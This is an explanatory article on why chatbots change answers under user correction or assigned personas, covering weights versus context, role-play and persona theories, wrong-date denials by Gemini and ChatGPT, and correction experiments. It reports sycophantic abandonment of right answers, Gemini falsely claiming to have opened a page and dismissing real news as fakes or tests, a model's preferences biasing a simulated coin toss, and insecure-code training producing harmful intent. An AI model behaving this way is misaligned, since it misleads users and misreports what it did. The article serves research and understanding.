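# How user corrections and assigned personas change a chatbot's answers

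## How a chatbot comes to give an answer and play a part

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary written language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developer has trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The same model can give different answers to the same question, because the answer depends on the conversation so far as well as on the training. Users commonly change the answer by correcting the chatbot when they think it is wrong, or by asking it to play a role, such as a doctor or a historical figure. A correction can fix a mistake, but it can also cause the chatbot to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Playing a role can change just the tone of an answer or its content as well.

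For example, a user could simply ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia, ask after saying that it is Sydney, or ask after telling the chatbot to play a small child. The correct answer is Canberra, though many people guess Sydney, the largest city. The replies given here for these three cases are illustrations and don't come from an experiment.

### The weights and the context

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model's job as repeatedly predicting which token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) is likely to come next in a sequence. The model gives each possible next token a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), based on all the tokens so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-paragraph reply takes several hundred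 rounds of this.

To make such a machine hold a conversation, the developer formats the text like the script of a play. The user's message appears under one speaker's label, a second label cues the chatbot, and the model writes the chatbot's lines. The software hides the labels, so the user sees an exchange of messages instead of the single, growing document that the model receives. That document often opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that many products hide from the user. It may give the chatbot a name, a manner and today's date. The system prompt, the user's turns, the chatbot's earlier turns and any documents or search results make up the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next reply.

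When someone asks the Australian question plainly, the word "Canberra" isn't in the context. It comes from the weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model learned. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a paper on making unwanted personas hard to bring out, uses the notation π_θ(y | x, c) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to a user question x under a system prompt c. Across the three versions of the Australian question, only x and c vary, while θ stays the same.

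Researchers have found that models can rely too much on what they learned in training or too much on their context, the text they are given. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with their training. Context can also override a trained answer that it does not contradict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked the same question after an irrelevant passage about medieval poetry. The paper cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their trained answer in over 60 per cent of such cases.

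Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the material. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gave five models a single source without reminding them of their own competing answer. Four of them followed the source at least 94 per cent of the time, however certain they were of the trained answer, and the quality of the evidence was the best predictor of whether a model would follow the source. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models kept to their trained knowledge more often as the passage in front of them became less plausible. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on contradictions within the context and found that they consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier.

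Some evidence suggests that the choice between the two sources, the model's weights and the context, has a simple basis inside the model. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) that governs this choice. Pushing the activations along that direction, a technique called steering, moved answers from the weights towards the context or back again. The same direction worked across different datasets and kinds of fact, and in four model families the push made models use information in the prompt more. The direction seems to reflect a general preference for one source over the other, and the preferred source may be wrong.

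### What a correction can and cannot alter

A correction is a user turn, so it enters the context but doesn't change the weights θ. Shanahan and his co-authors give the example of a model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which has no web access or way to find out the date. If a user asks who the reigning champions are, it will name France, the 2018 winners. If the user then tells it about Argentina's win, it can talk sensibly about Argentina as champions for the rest of that conversation, but it will still name France to the next user who asks.

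Some products save notes from one conversation and paste them into later ones. This makes a correction last longer for that user, but the notes are still context. A developer may also train a later version of the model on new text. That is a separate process, and Augenstein cites its cost as one difficulty in correcting what the weights contain.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly a model accepts false claims that appear only in its context, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers had another model write twenty system prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. The prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the claim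 itself. But it often dropped a claim when the researchers told it to set aside what it had been taught and reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Claims trained into the weights instead, with 40,000 synthetic documents, mostly survived the same challenges.

These claims were false, and most of them contradicted something the model had learned, so the weights favored a different answer. A true correction about something absent from the training text should conflict less with the weights. But the experiment shows that text in the context can steer much of the model's reasoning and still quickly lose its influence when someone challenges it.

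A user's remark also doesn't show the model whether it is true. If the user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model can check this only against its weights and the rest of the context, unless it can run a search. It might reply that the capital is Canberra and that Sydney is the largest city, or it might apologise and agree that the capital is Sydney. The second reply is an example of sycophancy, which means shifting towards what the user says or wants to hear without evidence that justifies it. Researchers suspect that one cause is training that rewards agreeable replies.

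Sycophancy is hard to spot because it depends on whether the chatbot had good reason to change its answer. Suppose the chatbot had said Sydney first and the user had objected that it was Canberra. Switching would give the right answer, but a chatbot that switches whenever anyone objects would also have switched. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing how the chatbot responds to right and wrong corrections.

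### The assistant is already a character

Developers have to turn a language model into the polite, knowledgeable assistant that answers "Canberra." Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, produces a base model, which continues any text in whatever manner the text suggests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how a base model becomes an assistant. Researchers at first did this with text alone. In one case, they put fourteen sample conversations at the top of the document, in all of which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, and the base model continued in the same way. Developers now add post-training, in which they give the model dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate.

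A persona is the character a model speaks as. Post-training builds a default persona, the assistant, into the weights, so a chatbot speaks as a character even when its system prompt is empty. An instruction to play a small child adds a second character on top of the assistant through context alone. Asked for the capital of Australia in that role, the model might answer "Sydney! It's got the big bridge!", since a child could well say that. The correct answer, Canberra, is still stored in the weights, and the model will likely give it if the user ends the game and asks again.

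Shanahan and his co-authors proposed understanding all of this as role-play. On their account, the most plausible continuation of a script is a line that suits the character, so a chatbot says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because a helpful and well-informed assistant would say that. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user has it produce its final answer a second time, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well, because it never picked one at the start. They also hold that the base model has no authentic voice underneath the parts it plays.

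This account sorts false answers without describing them as lies or honest errors. A model may be making things up, playing a truthful character with wrong information in the weights, or playing a deceiver. One can distinguish the first two by generating the answer many times, because inventions vary between attempts, while an error in the weights, like the French World Cup, comes out much the same each time. The child who says "Sydney" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because the model has the right information and the character has no wish to deceive, but the wrong answer suits the part.

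The role-play account has a serious gap, which its proponents acknowledged. They wrote about base models, and said that it was unclear how later training affects the account and that the distinction between the machine and the characters it simulates might start to break down. Every chatbot in ordinary use has had that later training. A critic could also object that the account is too flexible, because one can describe almost any output, after the fact, as some character's line. A reader commenting on the blog pauldfr attributes much of the role-play talk to a mistaken search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation could have an agent with its own beliefs.

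The persona selection model tries to fill the gap. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves the basic picture standing: the model still simulates a character, and training refines which character the Assistant is. The fuller copy of *the persona selection model* on an online forum states this in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas. Each training example, a message x with an approved reply y, then counts as evidence about the Assistant, and characters who would have given that reply gain weight. As Bayes's rule has it,

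P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can narrow it further. Corrections may do this too, though that is an inference rather than a finding. Once the Assistant has given way over Sydney, the document contains an Assistant who gives way, which is evidence about how its next line should go.

The best evidence for the view is that training can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In an experiment that the post discusses, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it later claimed that the United States has 38 states, although nobody had trained it on the number of states. The result makes sense if the training had raised the probability that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century. Measurements inside models also support the view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*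 (2026) found internal directions for character traits within the first 0.22 per cent of one model's pre-training, and most of them could still steer the model after post-training, though the work covered only four traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the assistant, on this view, as a privileged persona among the many that the model can still produce.

In *the persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, and one of their tests shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the user's line with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The base model typically split about evenly. A model that was only simulating a person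 tossing a coin should do the same, so the Assistant's preferences had influenced what the model wrote as the user.

One commenter on the forum objected more generally that the theory explains results only after they are known. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a wish to harm people, which the theory explains on the grounds that malicious characters write such code. Had the model stayed harmless, the commenter argued, the theory could have explained that too, because most people who write insecure code are merely careless. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and cited the birds, which the commenter admitted were harder to explain away. The co-author's argument about the birds is stronger, but the commenter's request for surprising predictions made in advance is fair.

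### In what sense a model believes something

People naturally say that a chatbot "knows" the capital is Canberra, or "believes" the user who says Sydney. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that such words encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein answer several sceptical arguments, including the claim that a system whose only input is text cannot understand anything about the world outside it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the term "quasi-beliefs" and attributes them to an entity bound to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

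Studying corrections and personas doesn't require showing that a model literally has beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) make no such claim and use "belief" as shorthand for things they can measure. They draw on four kinds of evidence. The first is what the model says when asked. The second is whether it defends a claim, which they test by putting the claim into the chatbot's own earlier turn and challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". The third is whether it reasons from the claim, which they test with a further question whose answer depends on it. The fourth comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activations. They fit theirs with 800 true and 800 false statements so that it can score whether the model represents a new statement as true.

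What a chatbot says, what it reasons from, what it will defend and what a probe reads can all differ. For example, a chatbot that has conceded that Australia's capital is Sydney might next be asked where an ambassador should fly to present credentials to the Australian government. If it says Canberra, the concession changed only its stated answer. The cake temperatures were a real case, since the prompted model reasoned from the false claims but then failed to defend them. For the model playing a small child, what it says can be compared with what a probe reads, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted roles change a model's statements far more than the probe's readings. They caution that a probe may be detecting how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

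## When a chatbot has the wrong date or denies recent events

Some of the most stubborn refusals on record by chatbots to accept a correction concern what year it is or who holds office. Corrections about the date should be the easiest to accept, since only the user has a calendar, but in several of these cases the user offered good evidence and the model explained it away.

### Where the default date comes from

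A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. If the context doesn't give the current date, the model can only infer it from what it learned before the cutoff. Many of its other background assumptions, such as who is president and which products are new, depend on this inference. Together, these assumptions make up the model's factual frame, and a model that gets the year wrong usually gets other facts wrong too.

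Two ways of measuring the default year come from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* One was simply to ask. The other was to give the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and look at the verb that came next, then repeat this for other years. "Was" implies that the year is over, and "will" implies that it is still to come. They took the model's implied present to be the first year for which

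P(was, were) < P(is, are, will).

Across 13 base models, that year fell within about ten months of the end of the training text on average. The year the models stated matched their training text much less closely. Two base models trained on text up to 2023 gave average answers between 2011 and 2016, and settled on 2023 only after their developer fine-tuned them on example dialogues. When the researchers moved every year in those dialogues forward by 200, the smaller model gave the year as 2223. So the year a chatbot states comes largely from post-training, while its verb tenses follow pre-training.

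Models also tend to place their own cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs developers state with the ones their models give. Anthropic gives January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model answered April 2024. Claude 3 Opus was trained on text up to August 2023 but gave a cutoff in 2021. This is probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff. Developers' dates are also approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date.

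Thin coverage of recent events may explain an odd line in one of Anthropic's system prompts. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training text, seven months after the inauguration. Unless the line was left over from an older prompt, the training text covered the inauguration, but a much larger body of older text outweighed that coverage. Augenstein calls this kind of conflict within the weights an intra-memory conflict and expects it for facts that change over time.

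Chatbots can be much less accurate about recent events. In *RealFactBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, judged 70 per cent of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 49 per cent of claims from 2025 onwards. Some of that gap could come from differences in the claims' difficulty.

Missing information alone doesn't explain why a model denies an event, because the model could just say it doesn't know. But training text also mentions dates later than when it was written. In text written by the end of 2024, a passage dated 2026 is almost always a forecast, a plan, fiction or a typing error, and can't be a news report. Real news from 2026 in the context therefore resembles the kinds of text where such dates appeared in training. Developers also test their models with invented scenarios and fake documents, so a model may instead treat the news as part of a test.

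### The Gemini cases

Users of Google's Gemini 2.5 encountered this problem in the spring of 2025. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user told the model that the date was April 3, 2025. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, Gemini compared that date with its own "internal knowledge" of April 2024 and listed possible explanations: the user had made a typo (marked as most likely), sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. The list didn't include the possibility that the user was right. The reply then cited an "internal system clock", which the model does not have.

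Another thread, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), describes a user who sent the model a link to a website that shows the current time. The model replied that it had opened the page and that it gave a date in May 2024. The user then sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called it hypothetical.

The best-known case came that November, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to Gemini 3 the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pre-training text ran only through 2024, and when Karpathy told it that the date was November 17, 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it answered that they were AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways". *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's own account,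 in which the model argued that even real Wikipedia entries were fabricated.

Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news, found that the headlines he had shown it were true, and apologised at length. This is a single anecdote, and Karpathy thought the model might have been an earlier version with "a stale system prompt", so it can't show how often ordinary users met the same behaviour. It is still informative because the search confirmed much of what he had already pasted in, so only the way the facts reached the model had changed.

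A chatbot can still doubt recent events after searching the web. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), Jeff Kaufman described asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described news items from 2026 as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". When he asked about the vice president hosting a radio show from the White House, its reasoning called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and treated the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. When he asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2, which Kaufman was using at work, as a fictional projection.

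Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the problem. A commenter on a forum copy of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the problem was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that misleads a model about its situation. This is a sensible guess, since a model trained to treat strange claims in its context as suspect might well treat strange news the same way.

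In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user described sharing a picture from his security camera and getting a reply that disputed the year. He played along and offered what he called "really good evidence" that he knew the future. By his account, the model's replies eventually accepted that he was writing from 2025 but still gave the model's own date as April 2024.

### Prior odds and the strength of evidence

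Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The odds before seeing the evidence are called the prior odds, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence is strong when it is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Nobody has shown that a language model does this calculation internally, but the rule helps explain why good evidence can fail to change its answer.

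Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024 and a user says it is November 2025. The model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the year is 2025 rather than 2024. All numbers here are invented.

| Evidence, in order | Chance of seeing it if it is 2025 | Chance of seeing it if it is 2024 | Likelihood ratio | Odds of 2025 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says it is 2025 | 90% | 3% | 30 | 30 to 1,000 (about 3%) |
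| The user pastes in articles and images | 60% | 30% | 2 | 60 to 1,000 (about 6%) |
| The model's own search returns news from 2025 | 90% | 0.09% | 1,000 | 60 to 1 (about 98%) |

The user's claim that it is 2025 makes that year thirty times more likely relative to 2024, but the model still assigns 2024 a probability of about 97 per cent. The articles add little evidence, because someone pretending that it was 2025 might also supply fake articles. The user doesn't control the search results, so a hoax explains them much less well. This fits what happened to Karpathy.

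Changing one number in Kaufman's examples changes the outcome. If the model takes seriously the idea that it is in a test with simulated search results, then seeing results from 2025 would not be surprising even in 2024. Raising the chance of seeing them in 2024 from 0.09 per cent to 30 per cent lowers the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 3. The final odds are then 180 to 1,000, or about 15 per cent. The search can still supply the right name for the visible answer, but it no longer corrects the year.

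The model's doubt about the user is reasonable given its starting odds, but those odds are wrong. Every conversation with a chatbot takes place after its training text ends, usually by months and sometimes by years. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, has training text up to January 2026 and came out in April. A model that took this into account would expect to be out of date. Even with prior odds of 1 to 1, the user's word alone would bring the odds to 30 to 1 in favour of 2025, or about 97 per cent.

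The chatbot's talk of a man from the future is harder to explain. A user's accurate knowledge of later events is evidence against a typo or a joke, but it is equally probable whether the year is 2025 or someone is sending messages back from 2025. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is 1, so only the prior odds can favor one over the other, and no sensible prior favors time travel. Perhaps the model had begun to treat the conversation as a story, which would also fit the role-play account of chatbots.

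### Research on conflicts between weights and context

Well before chatbots argued with people about the date, researchers were measuring whether models follow their training or the text they are given, and the early results seemed to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* collects several of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages so that the text contradicted what models had learned, and the models kept their trained answer 47 per cent of the time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages at once, and the models kept their trained answer in fewer than 3.6 per cent of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the contrary answer, and models followed them 96 per cent of the time.

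These figures are easier to reconcile in terms of likelihood ratios. A passage with one name swapped is weak evidence, because the rest of it may still fit the old answer. A coherent passage is stronger evidence, and many passages together can be stronger still. But the experiments mostly concern single facts. A new year conflicts with many things the model has learned, so the date is probably harder to correct than most of those facts.

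More recent models can also rely too much on the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent on tasks that required its own knowledge, but 33.7 per cent when the context held a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. Training a model to defer to its context might have helped Karpathy, but it would have made this result worse. According to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), current methods for handling such conflicts still favour one source or the other and cannot adjust the balance to the case.

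Research on models' internals hasn't produced an easy fix either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Yu and colleagues that some attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text, promote the learned answer while others promote the one in the context. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably push a model either way. This seems slightly at odds with the single steering direction that Lou and colleagues found, though a direction in the model's overall activations could be steadier than any one head.

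### Putting the date in the system prompt

The easiest remedy is to state today's date in the system prompt. Users in the *Time craziness from the past* thread disagreed about whether this worked for Gemini 2.5. One recommended it, another replied that the model ignored the date, and the first then posted an exchange in which Gemini used it to count the days left in an experiment.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the remedy more systematically, with system prompts that gave each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current one. A small model they had fine-tuned to use such prompts stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7 per cent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had the best result for verb tenses, which matched just over half the time, and it stated every year correctly.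 Editing the weights directly could change the year implied by the tenses, but then the stated year hardly changed.

Most of those target years were decades or centuries away, which is a harder test than moving a model forward by one year, and all the models were small by 2026 standards. Choosing the wrong tense is also a much milder error than calling the news a hoax. Still, the experiment shows that a model can state the right date while other parts of its behaviour continue to follow the old one. Kaufman's examples look like a more elaborate version of this, since Gemini's prompt included the date but its reasoning treated it as part of the fiction.

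A system prompt can also tell the model that time has passed since its training. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from today's date. If a user mentions something later, the model should say that it often can't know whether the event happened. This is an attempt to correct the prior in the odds calculation. Anthropic doesn't report a test on that page, so it's unclear how well this works. The company also says that its updates to these prompts don't apply to developers who use the model through its programming interface.

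### Search, and the news of January 2026

A search tool can supply facts that nobody could have written into the system prompt in advance, if the text it retrieves contains the answer. But the system has to call the tool. In the Gemini 2.5 thread, users noticed that Google's consumer website gave the right date while AI Studio, its site for developers, did not. One of them explained that models in AI Studio have no tools by default.

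Some chatbots have denied a major news event even with search available. On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected the premise of the question and blamed "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios", as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

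WIRED called such errors expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. The centre argues in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026) that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the error came from an inconsistent decision about when to search. Live search is slow and expensive, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted fewer resources to the answer.

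The Tow Center's argument is more convincing, because a company that advertises live search can't blame a failure to search on the cutoff. Its retest is weak evidence, though. The Tow Center asked one question two days later, when there was far more coverage to find, and the same chatbot can answer differently from one attempt to the next. The cutoff still explains why ChatGPT's answer without search was a flat denial. It may also affect whether the model searches, since a model working from 2024 information can treat a question about the capture of Maduro as a false premise to correct rather than news to look up.

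### Whether current models still do it

The problem continued after January. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on a personal blog, quotes a user who told ChatGPT on April 22, 2026 that Zohran Mamdani had been mayor of New York since New Year's Day. ChatGPT repeated that the user was wrong. This is again a single conversation, and it is the latest clear denial among these cases, so they don't show how models released since then behave.

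Anthropic's system prompts offer some indirect evidence. Willison found that the company dropped the line about Trump from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose training text runs to January 2026. A later cutoff makes old corrections unnecessary, but new events soon require others. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted that August, describes these events as having happened after the model's training cutoff and instructs the model not to deny the suspension.

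## What in a user's correction changes the answer

The users who argued with Gemini about the year told it the right date, and some also sent articles or screenshots. Many corrections contain much less. A user may just ask the question again, or say that the answer looks wrong without suggesting a different one.

### Objecting and supplying an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, divides a correction into two parts: what the user does (ask again, agree or object) and the supplied answer, which is a specific alternative the user states, whether right or wrong. "No, it's Canberra" contains both an objection and a supplied answer, so if the model then changes its answer, we can't tell which part caused the change. Tran therefore varied the two parts separately in the user's second message, while keeping the short factual question and the model's first answer the same.

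The most detailed results come from testing Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 200 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model's first answers were right on 119 questions and wrong on 81.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
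| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer, with no objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer, with no objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Most of the repairs came from messages that contained the right answer, and adding an objection to those messages repaired only eight more errors. Messages that contained a wrong answer were almost as effective at making the model abandon a right one. Tran concludes that the supplied answer, not the objection, changes the model's answer.

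That fairly describes how corrections fix wrong answers, but objections clearly affect how often the model abandons right ones. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model lost 71 of its 119 right answers. Tran compares this to added randomness, since the message pushes the model off its answer without pointing it to another. Oddly, a wrong answer from the user did more harm alone than with an objection. Perhaps open disagreement leads the model to compare the two answers, while it treats a flat statement as new information, but the experiment can't settle this.

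Tran tested combinations of eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and six collections of questions, and later withdrew one model's results because its replies broke off early. In every remaining full-size combination, objecting with the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. The exact wording made little difference to this pattern. "I think it's" followed by the right answer led to a repair on 29.5 per cent of questions, compared with 4.5 per cent for "I think you might be off".

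The models differed much more in how well they resisted wrong answers. On 200 trivia questions, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers when an objection offered a wrong one, while Microsoft's Phi-4 lost only eight. Phi-4 still accepted the right answer on 50 questions when the objection offered it.

Some of the scores are too high because Tran's main method counted a reply as right if it contained the right name, even if the model had mentioned the name only to reject it. This mattered most for Mistral-7B, whose repairs on TriviaQA fell from 49 to 39 on a closer reading.

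### Errors that outlast repeated asking

Asking the model a second time corrected none of the 81 errors in the table. Tran then tried other methods. Repeated asking had corrected two errors by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. A fresh chat containing only the original question corrected none, and neither did an instruction to reply "ABSTAIN" if the model wasn't confident. The model abstained on 94 per cent of these questions, but this caution wasn't useful because it also abstained on 62 per cent of the questions it had been getting right.

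When the user supplied the right answer, the model repaired between 75 and 95 per cent of the 81 errors, depending on the wording. The model often copied the user's words, but copying can't explain all the repairs. When the user gave a different accepted name for the same answer, the repair rate was still 77 per cent, and only about half of the repaired replies repeated that name exactly.

Tran's set-up always took the most probable token, so the same question in a new chat should produce nearly the same answer. This makes the failure of the fresh chat less surprising. Consumer chatbots usually draw tokens at random instead, so a fresh chat with one might do better on errors where the right answer was nearly as probable as the wrong one.

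Tran also set the method in advance and repeated the test on larger sets of persistent errors from four models, including one with 32 billion parameters. A message that gave no answer counted as an effective repair if it corrected at least 15 per cent of a model's persistent errors. No such message did so under the main scoring method. Under an alternative method, an "I don't know" message reached exactly 15 per cent for Llama-3-8B, but nine of the 24 repaired answers also counted as correct before the message. None of the messages asked the model to reason step by step, and bare objections do repair errors in some experiments where the model writes a long reply.

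Tran also tested whether a retrieved document could replace the user's knowledge, since a user who already knows the right answer has less need of the chatbot. A standard search method ranked sentences from documents about each question, and Tran inserted one sentence into the chat. The top-ranked sentence repaired 22 to 27 per cent of persistent errors in the four models. The highest-ranked sentence that contained the answer repaired 67 to 76 per cent, while the highest-ranked sentence that didn't contain it repaired at most 12 per cent, or 16 per cent under the alternative scoring.

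Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had been getting right, from 100 per cent to 78 per cent for two of the models, 65 per cent for a third and 30 per cent for the fourth. Checking that a source contains the answer before using it to correct a chatbot requires knowing the answer. When Tran instead filtered passages by the model's own answer, the passages repaired only 2 to 12 per cent of errors. The single-sentence test covered only trivia, where the answer is usually a short name that a sentence either contains or lacks.

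### The same two answers, side by side or as a rebuttal

Tran goes beyond the supplied answer and also concludes that a user's phrasing doesn't move the model. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions gives good reason to doubt this. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second model's answer in several ways. In one version, the first model saw both answers in a single message and judged which was more accurate. In the others, the second model's answer came as a user's reply to the first model's own. The first model's original answer was right in about half the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the second model's answer was right.

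These are averages for eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick:

| How the rival answer arrived | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with the model as judge | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| From the user, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 |
| From the user, answer only, in formal wording | 16% | 32% | 15 |
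| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 22 |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 17 |

The last column is the models' selectivity, the rate of accepting right suggestions minus the rate of giving way to wrong ones. The first two rows contain the same pair of answers, so the setting explains why models gave up right answers more often when a user objected than when they acted as a judge. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80 per cent of its right answers to a user and 43 per cent as a judge. Only GPT-4o mini gave up right answers more often as a judge.

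Wording made an even larger difference. Models adopted the supplied answer 84.5 per cent of the time when told "The answer should be C" and 24.1 per cent of the time when given the formal message, though neither included any reasoning. The formal message asked the model to assess some "reasoning" and then gave only a letter, so it may have looked like a weak case. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that phrasing doesn't matter. The supplied answer seems to determine which answer the model switches to, while the wording affects how readily it switches. Tran's own results fit this too, since a wrong answer displaced 77 right ones when the user stated it flatly and 30 when the user added an objection.

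Kim and Khashabi advise users to open a new session and ask the model to evaluate both answers. The table supports this advice for users who don't know which answer is right, though selectivity is only about four points higher than with a reasoned rebuttal. Users who are sure of the right answer would do better to state it flatly, since models accepted 93 per cent of right corrections in that form. But models also accepted wrong corrections most often in that form, so it works badly for users who are confident but mistaken.

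### The model's view of its own earlier answer

When a user objects, the model rereads its earlier answer, which is still in the context, before replying. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested the effect of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then reported advice from another language model and gave that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could decide whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. They either left the first model's answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

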